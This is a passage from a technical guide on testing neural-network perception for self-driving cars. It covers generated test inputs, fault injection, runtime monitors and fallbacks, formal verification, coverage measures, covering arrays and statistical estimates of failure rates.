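4. Use the model to predict the scores of the 125 tests with three changes.

Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including traffic signs and objects in driving scenes. They report 60–80% fewer runs of the network and an error below 7% for scores averaged over groups of combinations.

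The predictions were least accurate for the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, which is where safety engineers most need accuracy. The error in the average score reached 0.109 for these combinations, so a predicted score of 0.60 could mean a true score of 0.49. Arif and colleagues define the error as the predicted score minus the true one but describe positive errors as pessimistic, when by that definition they are optimistic. It is therefore unclear whether the model tended to be too optimistic. An engineer can avoid the problem by testing the network on the severe combinations instead of predicting its scores. With 1,000 driving images, 27 combinations need 27,000 runs of the network, which take 15 minutes at 30 images a second.

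TestifAI leaves the user to decide which combinations are realistic. Arif and colleagues suggest using a measure of image quality as a filter, but they found that one image can be recognisable while another with the same score is not.

### Generated images that are not valid tests

A blurred image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but generative models can make larger changes that may turn an image into nonsense or a picture of something else. If a program alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, a network that answers "8" is right, but an automatic oracle that still expects "3" would record a failure.

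*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measured how often this happens. It used three kinds of generative model to produce images that misled a classifier, and two of 364 human assessors then judged each image. The table shows the results at the larger of two step sizes for diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise.

| Subject | Images that misled the classifier | Both assessors found valid | Also kept the correct label |
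|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only four of the 95 reported failures on house numbers were confirmed as classifier errors. Some of the others may also be genuine, because the study left out images on which the assessors disagreed. With smaller steps, only 66 house numbers misled the classifier, but the original label was still correct for 15 of them, so a tool that reports fewer failures may find more real ones.

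Earlier tools had the same weakness. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared five of them and found that between 9% and 79% of their valid house-number images kept the correct label, depending on the tool. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that a tool called SinVAD had a perfect success rate on a large collection of photographs, but achieved it with invalid images, some completely black.

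*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports that people still recognised the original object in 79% of the images its newer method generated, compared with 46% and 29% for two other tools. The 46% figure comes from only four images. The method also misled a detector in every driving scene it generated, but the assessors did not judge those scenes.

A generator's settings also affect the test inputs it produces. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) moved each generated image part of the way towards the model's average image. This raised the number of handwritten digits people accepted from 11 to 20 out of 25, but made the accepted digits less varied.

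None of these studies had people check images of pedestrians, so their percentages do not apply directly to the braking car. An engineer can estimate how many of the reported failures are real by checking a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled images are valid and keep their label, 1,000 reported failures contain roughly 300 real ones.

### Unfamiliar objects and deliberate manipulation

A network trained to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and cars has no correct label for a fallen tree, so the tester has to judge the vehicle's behaviour or check whether a monitor rejects the image. Testers can create such cases by withholding a type of object from training and showing it to the network afterwards.

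The choice of unfamiliar object determines how hard the test is. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* includes a checker for handwritten digits whose developers used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. A coat differs from a digit far more than a person in a wheelchair differs from a person on foot, so a monitor that passes a test with such obvious differences may still fail one with subtler differences.

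Unfamiliar objects can also appear inside the sensor system. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) shows an overhead view that a car's software had assembled from several cameras. A giant fly seemed to block the road, apparently because an insect had landed on one lens.

Deliberate manipulation means altering the surroundings or the sensor data to cause an error, either physically, for example with a pattern on a surface, or electronically, for example with false laser reflections. Nascimento and colleagues point out that very different methods lead to the same few errors: the system reports an object that is not there, misses one that is, or puts it in the wrong place. Engineers can therefore test separately whether a manipulation still misleads the network as the car approaches and the angle and light change, and how the car responds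 to such an error.

Network tests of this kind can produce more altered inputs than a team has time to run. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, train a stand-in for the tested network and make slightly damaged copies of it. They then test the network first on the inputs for which the copies' outputs differ from those of the undamaged stand-in. This method needs no access to the tested network's internals, so it also suits a detector bought from a supplier.

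Engineers should read the results differently if an attacker could cause the error, because an attacker can choose when to cause it. An error that causes a collision in only 1% of random situations is a rare hazard when it arises by chance, but an attacker who can wait for one of those situations may cause a collision almost every time.

### Injecting a fault and classifying the result

Fault injection tests how a system copes when one of its parts breaks. Engineers used it on conventional hardware and software long before they applied it to neural networks. It has four steps:

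1. **Choose a fault model.** This describes what breaks and how. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, the condition that starts it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is likely to cause. For the braking car, the camera image might freeze completely for half a second when a pedestrian is 20 m away, with a collision as the expected hazard.
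2. **Inject the fault.** A tool flips a bit in a calculation, changes a variable or disconnects a sensor. The engineer also runs the scenario several times without the fault, for comparison.
3. **Observe the effect.** The test bench records the network's output, the driving commands and the car's movements, so that the engineer can see where the error stopped or how far it spread.
4. **Classify the result.** The fault is masked if the driving commands stay the same, detected if the system notices it or stops working, and hazardous if the car violates a safety requirement. Wrong commands that do no harm belong in a separate group, because they might be dangerous in another scenario.

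In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or left its lane. In 2,400 runs with DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the graphics processor's calculations.

| Result | Share of runs |
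|---|---|
| Masked | about 91% |
| Detected, because the software crashed or hung | 7.35% |
| Wrong driving commands, but no hazard | 1.9% |
| Hazardous | 0% |

A high share of faults were masked partly because the system receives new sensor data several times a second, so a correct result soon replaces a wrong one. It also combines several sensors and smooths its commands. But the scenarios were easy, with no vehicle behind the car and no lane changes by the car itself. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle the crashes and hangs, so the safety of about one run in 14 depends on a fallback that this experiment did not test.

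Testers can also inject errors further along, into the results that the perception software passes to the planner. Nascimento and colleagues simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights and injected errors in about half of them. Roughly 1% of the crossings without an injected error ended in a collision. The table shows how each error changed the odds of a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no error |
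|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region in the car's view | 4.9 times |
| Vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| View rotated 25° to the right | 7.2 times |
| View rotated 25° to the left | no significant change |
| Results delayed by 40 simulation cycles | 3.0 times |
| Results delayed by 20 simulation cycles | no significant change |

The difference between left and right probably comes from the direction of the crossing traffic. An engineer who had tried only the left rotation, or only the shorter delay, could have concluded that the car tolerates such errors. Because the method ignores the cause of an error, it works for any sensor and any network, but it does not show how often glare, a broken camera or an attacker would produce such an error.

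These experiments ran on ordinary computers. *FaultGene* (2026) combines injected faults with driving scenarios on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, and says that earlier tools generally lack this combination. Such a rig can show whether the car's own control unit detects a fault and how long it takes to respond.

### Random and guided injection

Most faults do no harm at most moments, so injecting them at random wastes many runs. Jha and colleagues therefore looked for safe situations that a fault would make unsafe. They compared the free distance ahead of the car with the distance it needs to stop.

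In the running example, the car stops with 3.8 m to spare. If the camera freezes for half a second, the car needs 6.9 m more to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. With the pedestrian 40 m away, the car would still stop with 16.9 m to spare despite the same fault.

To find such moments, the team built a statistical model of how an error in one variable affects the others and the car's next movement. Simulating all 98,400 possible faults they had listed would have taken 615 days. The model identified 561 of them as critical in less than four hours, and 460 of these proved hazardous. All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 moments. Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks revealed no hazards.

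This comparison overstates the benefit of guidance. If the random injections had been drawn evenly from the same list, they should have included about 23 of the 460 hazardous faults. Finding none suggests that they came from a milder set. Many of them flipped single bits in the processor, whereas the guided faults replaced whole outputs with extreme values. The published speed-up of 3,690 times also includes only the time taken to choose the faults. At nine minutes a run, confirming all 561 faults would take another 84 hours on one computer, which reduces the speed-up to about 170 times.

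Guided injection is still better for finding dangerous faults. Like any search, it cannot provide a failure rate, and testers cannot tell from the 460 confirmed hazards how many others the model missed. Random injection can help estimate a rate, but only if the injected faults resemble real ones in type and frequency.

### Testing the monitor and the fallback

A monitor checks whether the system can still rely on the learned component. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as switching to a backup computer or braking to a stop. Engineers have to test whether the monitor fails to raise an alarm when it should, how often it raises false ones, and how long the system takes to reach a safe state.

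Measuring missed alarms requires inputs on which the network fails. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* provides some, although its purpose was to check the images themselves. It used two automatic checkers that learn to reconstruct normal images and reject those they reconstruct badly. For one large collection of photographs, the test generators produced 80 images that the classifier misclassified. Both checkers accepted all 80, so they would have missed every failure if used as monitors.

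One of those checkers had a target of 0.01% false alarms. At 30 images a second, that is about 11 an hour, which is far too many if each one makes the car brake hard. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of them but would delay a genuine alarm by two images. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 m in that time. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the design. SMIRK's safety cage discards the detection instead of braking, so its false alarms caused the system to miss pedestrians.

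The time to a safe state includes every step from the fault to the end of the fallback. Suppose the detector hangs just as the pedestrian comes into view at 20 m. A hung program sends no error message, so the monitor has to wait for a result that never arrives.

| Step | Time with a 0.2 s wait | Time with a 0.1 s wait |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor waits for the missing result | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Backup computer takes control | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
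| Backup detects the pedestrian and starts to brake | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total delay | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Result | Hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h | Stops 1.0 m short |

The shorter wait prevents the collision, but it will also cause false alarms if the detector sometimes takes 0.12 seconds on a crowded street. A driver cannot replace the backup here, because the car travels 28 m in the two seconds a driver might need to look up and react.

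The fallback needs its own test scenarios, because a stop that is safe on an empty street may cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Engineers should also make the backup fail while the main system is working and check that the car reports the fault before it needs the backup, since a backup that has failed unnoticed offers no protection.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of a network and its monitor gives the rate at which both fail together only if the failures are independent. If a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its monitor fails to flag about one in 20 of those misses, independent failures would coincide about once in 20,000 encounters. When both use the same image, however, glare can affect both, so they would probably fail together more often.

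Suppose that 2% of encounters with pedestrians take place in low sun, and that both programs do much worse there.

| Light | Encounters | Missed by the network | Chance that the monitor stays silent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2,000 | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Other | 98,000 | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 5.1% | 48.8 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 100 × 5.1%, or about five encounters in which both fail. The true number is almost ten times as high, although the overall rates are correct. Even the table may understate the number of joint failures, since it is calculated as if the two fail independently within each kind of light.

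Fault injection can hide a system's vulnerability to faults that affect several components at once. When Jha and colleagues deleted obstacles from the output of DriveAV's detector, the car mostly stayed safe, partly because a separate network looks for free space on the road. The injected fault did not affect that network. Glare or a dirty lens could affect both networks, so an engineer has to disturb what they share, such as the camera, the power supply or the processor.

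Engineers should judge the monitor by its miss rate, the share of the network's failures for which it raises no alarm. To measure this, they run the network and the monitor on the same disturbed inputs, keep the cases in which the network failed, and count how many the monitor missed. If the network fails 40 times and the monitor misses 12 of those failures, its miss rate is 30%, regardless of how it performed on other images. The estimate is rough with so few failures, and engineers should calculate the rate separately for glare, rain and each type of fault.

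### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a defined set. For example, it might prove that a network still detects the pedestrian in one particular photograph whenever each pixel's brightness changes by at most one level out of 255. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels has 6.9 million values, so testing could not cover every combination of changes.

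One common approach calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose that a tiny network reports a pedestrian when this score is above zero:

score = max(0, 2*x* − *y*) − 0.3

If *x* can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*x* − *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the network reports the pedestrian for every permitted input.

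In a large network, the ranges grow wider with each layer because the calculation ignores how the values depend on one another. A range that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that an error exists. The verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and try again, but each split may double the number of cases, and it may run out of time without an answer.

The difficulty of proving properties of a neural network depends on how many inputs can vary, as well as on the network's size. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a whole region of flight conditions. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with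 about 138 million weights, but some of the tasks for that network allowed only a few pixels to change.

That limit on inputs remained in 2026. According to Arif and colleagues, current verifiers such as αβ-CROWN check all changes to a given input up to a fixed size. A guarantee for the whole network would require such a proof for every possible input. Engineers cannot define the set of possible inputs for a pedestrian detector, because the network has no full written specification. Arif and colleagues suggest using tests to find the conditions in which a network is weak, and then verifying selected inputs there.

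A proof also covers only one version of the network, so engineers have to repeat the proof if they retrain the network or compress it for the car's chip.

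## Measuring coverage and deciding what is still untested

Formal proofs cover only small sets of inputs, so most of the evidence about a pedestrian detector comes from tests. Engineers therefore need to know what those tests leave out. Coverage measures how much of the code, the network or the operating conditions a set of tests has exercised.

### Coverage of conventional code

Suppose the brake software contains this rule: brake if the time to collision is below four seconds and either the camera or the lidar reports a pedestrian. The rule has three conditions, which give eight combinations of true and false. Common coverage measures require different numbers of tests for it:

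- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. One test in which the car brakes is enough here.
- Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of each decision that the tests produce. It takes one test in which the car brakes and one in which it does not.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition affects the decision by itself. For each condition, two tests must differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions.

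Four tests achieve full MC/DC:

| Test | Below four seconds | Camera reports pedestrian | Lidar reports pedestrian | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do not brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of the time to collision, tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of the camera, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of the lidar. If the programmer left out the lidar, tests 1 and 2 would still pass and give full statement and branch coverage, but test 4 would fail. A rule with ten conditions typically needs 11 tests for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), while testing every combination would take 1,024. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires MC/DC for the most critical programs.

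Gaps in coverage are often more informative than a high score. If no test runs a line of code, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement. But even full coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement, such as what the system should do when the camera fails.

Researchers disagree about how closely code coverage relates to quality. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) consider the link well supported. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite a study that found little correlation between code coverage and defect detection.

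### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage barely measures how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the same code runs for every image. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of Python code in each of 15 networks.

*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of a network's basic units, which combines its inputs and produces a number. The measure is

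neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test / all neurons

where *t* is a threshold and the outputs are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ten inputs that gave full code coverage gave neuron coverage of at most 34%, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in three networks that steer a car.

The activation threshold strongly affects neuron coverage. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, a single input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 but only one (17%) at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. When so few inputs can reach nearly full coverage, the measure cannot distinguish a thorough test set from a superficial one.

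Later measures divide the outputs more finely or look at relationships between neurons:

| Measure | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | One of *k* equal sections of a neuron's output range on the training data, once a test produces a value in it |
| Neuron boundary coverage | The region above or below that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Only the region above that range |
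| Top-*k* neuron coverage | A neuron that is among the *k* most active in its layer in at least one test |
| Sign-sign coverage, modelled on MC/DC | A pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, if a change of sign in the first changes the sign of the second |

Some coverage scores can fall when tests are added. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that this should never happen, that the order of the tests should not affect the score, and that the score should have a known maximum. They examined NLC, a measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

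Adding a test can lower the NLC coverage score. NLC's developers dealt with this by ignoring any test that does so, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

### Does higher neuron coverage find more failures?

Early evidence for neuron coverage showed that it responds to the content of images. In a *DeepXplore* experiment on handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared about 46. Using neuron coverage to guide test generation made the tests more varied in all three runs, but each run found fewer inputs on which the compared networks disagreed, with a drop from 871 to 776 in the first run.

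In other early experiments, coverage rose when testers added adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a network, but it also rises when a tester simply adds more images. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5,000 ordinary images gave 58.53% coverage on the *k*-multisection measure. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

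Chen and colleagues compared test sets of equal size across nine combinations of network and data. In general, none of the five neuron-based measures had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise neuron coverage in eight networks, two of which steer a car, and generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

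Experiments that count adversarial attacks do not show whether coverage helps to find ordinary errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead groups similar misclassified images and counts each group as one fault. Across four combinations of network and image dataset, with five test-set sizes each, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. It was statistically significant in only two of the 20 comparisons.

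Geometric diversity, which measures how much the images' features differ, had higher correlations, from 0.25 to 0.39. These are still modest, so a varied test set can easily miss a fault.

Some evidence favours structural measures. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more "critical pathways" through a network failed more often in every network it examined. However, the method first selects which pathways count as critical, so this result does not support counting all neurons equally.

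*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and concludes that raising structural coverage does not necessarily improve error detection, and that its value as a sign of adequate testing is in serious doubt. It also reports that neuron coverage tends to rise with the number of classes in a test set, especially when there are few classes. Low coverage may therefore be a sign that the test images are too similar, but high coverage is weak evidence that testing is adequate.

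### Distance from the training data

Another approach asks how much each test differs from the examples on which the network trained. One such measure, called surprise adequacy, compares lists of neuron outputs instead of pixels. Its distance-based version is

surprise = *a* / *b*

where *a* is the distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network reports, and *b* is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 6, the surprise is 0.5. If *a* is 12, the surprise is 2, and the network is reporting "pedestrian" for something unlike the pedestrians in its training data.

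Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise values into sections, often 1,000, and counts the sections that the tests reach. The engineer has to set an upper limit on the range, because a picture of an apple would have a very high surprise value for a traffic-sign classifier but be useless as a test.

The evidence is mixed, though better than for neuron coverage. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a version based on probability had at least a moderate positive correlation with errors for more than half of the nine combinations. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no significant correlation with the number of faults for three of its four combinations. Part of the difference may come from counting errors rather than faults, since many errors in a test set can belong to one fault.

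Distance can also help an engineer choose which of 10,000 unlabelled street images to label first. The results conflict here too. Guo and colleagues cite one comparison in which selecting images by distance found errors earliest, and another in which selecting them by the network's uncertainty worked better overall.

The network can be wrong even when the distance is small. If glare hides a pedestrian so completely that the neurons respond as they would to an empty road, the distance will be as small as it is for an ordinary image.

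### Coverage of the operating conditions

An engineer cannot tell from the measures described so far whether anyone has tested the car at dusk. That requires dividing the operating conditions into categories, such as ranges of speed and types of light, and counting the categories that the tests include. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation, so the tests have to cover all the essential scenarios set out in the design.

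A coverage percentage depends on the categories used to calculate it, so it means little without a list of them. If an engineer divides light into day and night, one test in each gives 100% coverage. If the engineer then adds low sun as a third category, the same two tests give 67%.

An engineer has to check whether the catalogue of scenario categories is complete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One measures how much of the operating conditions a set of recorded scenarios covers, and the other measures how much of the driving data fits the catalogue. If 30 of 1,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians fit no category, perhaps because the person was pushing a bicycle, the catalogue covers 97% of the recordings. The engineer can use the other 30 to decide which categories to add.

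Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, says in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) that it knows of no publicly documented score for how well a set of scenarios covers the driving behaviours a system must master.

### Nine tests instead of 81

Testing every category once does not test how conditions combine. Suppose an engineer lists four weather and road factors with three values each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* factors appears in at least one row. The number *t* is the array's strength. With a strength of two, the array covers every pair, and nine tests are enough:

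| Test | Light | Fog | Road surface | Road shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sun | None | Dry | Straight |
| 2 | High sun | Light | Wet | Hilltop |
| 3 | High sun | Dense | Icy | Bend |
| 4 | Low sun | None | Wet | Bend |
| 5 | Low sun | Light | Icy | Straight |
| 6 | Low sun | Dense | Dry | Hilltop |
| 7 | Night | None | Icy | Hilltop |
| 8 | Night | Light | Dry | Bend |
| 9 | Night | Dense | Wet | Straight |

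Four factors with three values each form six pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each test covers six of them, and nine tests can cover all 54 exactly once. At least nine tests are needed because light and fog alone have nine combinations.

Covering every pair of factor values takes fewer tests than covering every combination, and the difference grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 tests can cover every pair.

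Some pairs may be impossible. If "rain" were one of the weather values, a row might combine it with a dry road. Deleting that row would also remove the other pairs it covers, so the engineer has to generate a new array that excludes the impossible pair.

For a learned component, each row should be a group of tests, because small differences between images can change the result. An engineer might run 100 versions of each row, with different people, clothes and positions, and report the failure rate for each row. Testing all 81 combinations this way would take 8,100 runs, compared with 900 for the nine rows.

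### What the nine tests miss

Suppose the network misses pedestrians when low sun reflects off a straight, wet road. Low sun and a wet road occur together only in test 4, where the road bends, so all nine tests could pass. There are 108 possible combinations of values for any three of the four factors, and the nine tests cover only 36 of them. An array of strength three would cover all 108 with 27 tests, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of values for all four factors.

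A failed row also doesn't identify the cause. If test 4 fails, the cause could be a single value, any of its six pairs, or a larger combination, so the engineer has to run more tests to find out.

A larger array does not help if the engineer never listed the factor that matters. The table does not list clothing, so all nine tests could show the woman in business clothes from SMIRK's test images and still cover every pair. None would include the construction worker, whom SMIRK with its safety cage missed far more often.

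Engineers can reduce this risk by varying unlisted details at random instead of keeping them fixed. If they picked one of SMIRK's three pedestrians at random for each of the nine tests, the chance that the worker never appeared would be (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%. But this works only for details that the simulator can vary. Recordings of real drives and incident reports may reveal other details.

Some researchers have a program learn the factors. Guo and colleagues describe input distribution coverage, in which a generative model learns a short list of features from the training images and the tests must cover combinations of those features. The learned features can capture differences that nobody named, but a feature missing from the training images will also be missing from the list. A learned feature may also have no clear meaning, which makes it hard to tell a test driver or a regulator what remains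 untested.

### Choosing a measure and reporting the gaps

The right measure depends on the decision it has to support.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding untested logic in the brake software | Statement, branch or MC/DC coverage | Rules that nobody wrote |
| Choosing which images to label first | Distance from the training data, or the network's uncertainty | Pedestrians that the network mistakes for ordinary background |
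| Checking that test images are varied | Geometric diversity | Conditions that matter on the road but change the images little |
| Choosing which scenarios to add | Coverage of operating conditions, with a covering array for combinations | Unlisted factors and larger combinations |
| Checking the list of conditions | Share of recorded driving that fits the list | Events too rare to appear in the recordings |

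Neuron coverage is not in the table because the evidence gives engineers little reason to prefer it for any of these purposes.

A report also has to distinguish the conditions an engineer requested from those the simulator produced. *WM-Cov* (2026) does this for simulators that generate driving scenes with a learned model. It replaces a single score with a set of results, including valid failures, distinct types of failure, invalid scenarios and duplicates.

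Suppose that in test 6 the simulator draws the fog but leaves out the low sun, and the engineer discards the run. The plan covered all 54 pairs, but the valid tests covered only 48, or 89%. The report should name the six missing pairs, such as low sun with dense fog, because the percentage doesn't show which combinations are untested.

The team then has to decide, for each gap, whether to run the missing test on another bench, explain why the combination cannot occur, or exclude it from the operating conditions. If the maker excludes icy roads, the car still has to recognise ice and respond safely, and the team has to test that too.

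The practitioners whom Song and colleagues consulted had no agreed target for scenario coverage, and reaching one would not show that a car is safe, because coverage counts the conditions tested regardless of the results. A car that hits the pedestrian in all nine tests has the same pair coverage as one that stops every time. Coverage also gives every pair equal weight, although drivers may meet low sun on a wet road far more often than dense fog at night. A team can use a coverage target to decide where to test next, but it needs a statistical rule to decide when it has enough evidence about how often the car fails.

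## Estimating how often the system will fail

A failure rate is the number of failures per hour, per mile or per encounter with a pedestrian in ordinary use. Engineers cannot calculate it directly from tests chosen for being dangerous, such as those found by a search. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, sorted US crash reports on automated vehicles into 20 clusters and built one simulated scenario from each. At least one scenario takes place on a traffic circle, although only one of the 235 crashes did. If a car failed in ten of the 20 scenarios, the resulting 50% would depend on how the researchers clustered the crashes and would not be the share of drives that end in a crash.

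### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

To estimate a rate, engineers need a probability distribution over the operating conditions, meaning how often each kind of light, weather, speed and pedestrian behaviour occurs where the car will drive. They can build one from recorded drives, weather records and traffic counts. They then draw tests from it at random, or test each situation separately and combine the results:

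failure probability = sum over all situations of (share of encounters × failure probability in that situation)

In the earlier example of a network and its monitor, 2% of encounters with pedestrians took place in low sun. The network missed 4% of those pedestrians and 0.02% of the others, or 0.1% overall. In a city where low sun accounts for 6% of encounters, the same network would miss 0.26% of pedestrians.

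A failure rate therefore describes a system in a particular place. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that test results support a prediction only if the tests are statistically representative of later use.

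### What a clean record supports

Suppose that each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, an engineer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

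If the car stops in time in 3,000 randomly drawn encounters, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true probability were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most one such series in 20 would have no failures. If the car fails once, the team needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

The bound uses only passes and failures, so it applies to a learned component as well as to conventional code. But it covers only the average failure probability over all encounters. If 2% of the 3,000 encounters had low sun, only 60 runs tested that condition, and 60 runs without a failure support a failure probability below 5% in low sun.

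### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

For a rate per hour, *n* becomes the number of test hours. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car, or 34 years for a thousand cars.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no statistical method avoids this problem. Its example is a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

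Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly the rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the rate the flight computer needs and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowing in data from a command and control system. Reaching a mean time to failure of 289 units required testing for 22 times that long, and reaching 1,054 units required testing for 71 times that long. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause a failure.

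The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. If three versions each run once a second and fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that this rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour if the failures are not independent. Testers can confirm independence at this level only by counting joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

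These arguments set no universal limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard that does not require quantification.

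A system that acts only rarely is one of the easier cases. Suppose the car needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours and may miss one at most once in a million hours. It may then fail in at most one encounter out of 1,000, and supporting that claim takes 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure. At ten seconds each, these take about eight hours, instead of three million hours of ordinary driving. The team still has to count ghost braking per hour, because it can happen at any moment.

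### How many miles of driving are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to automated cars. It used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
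|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
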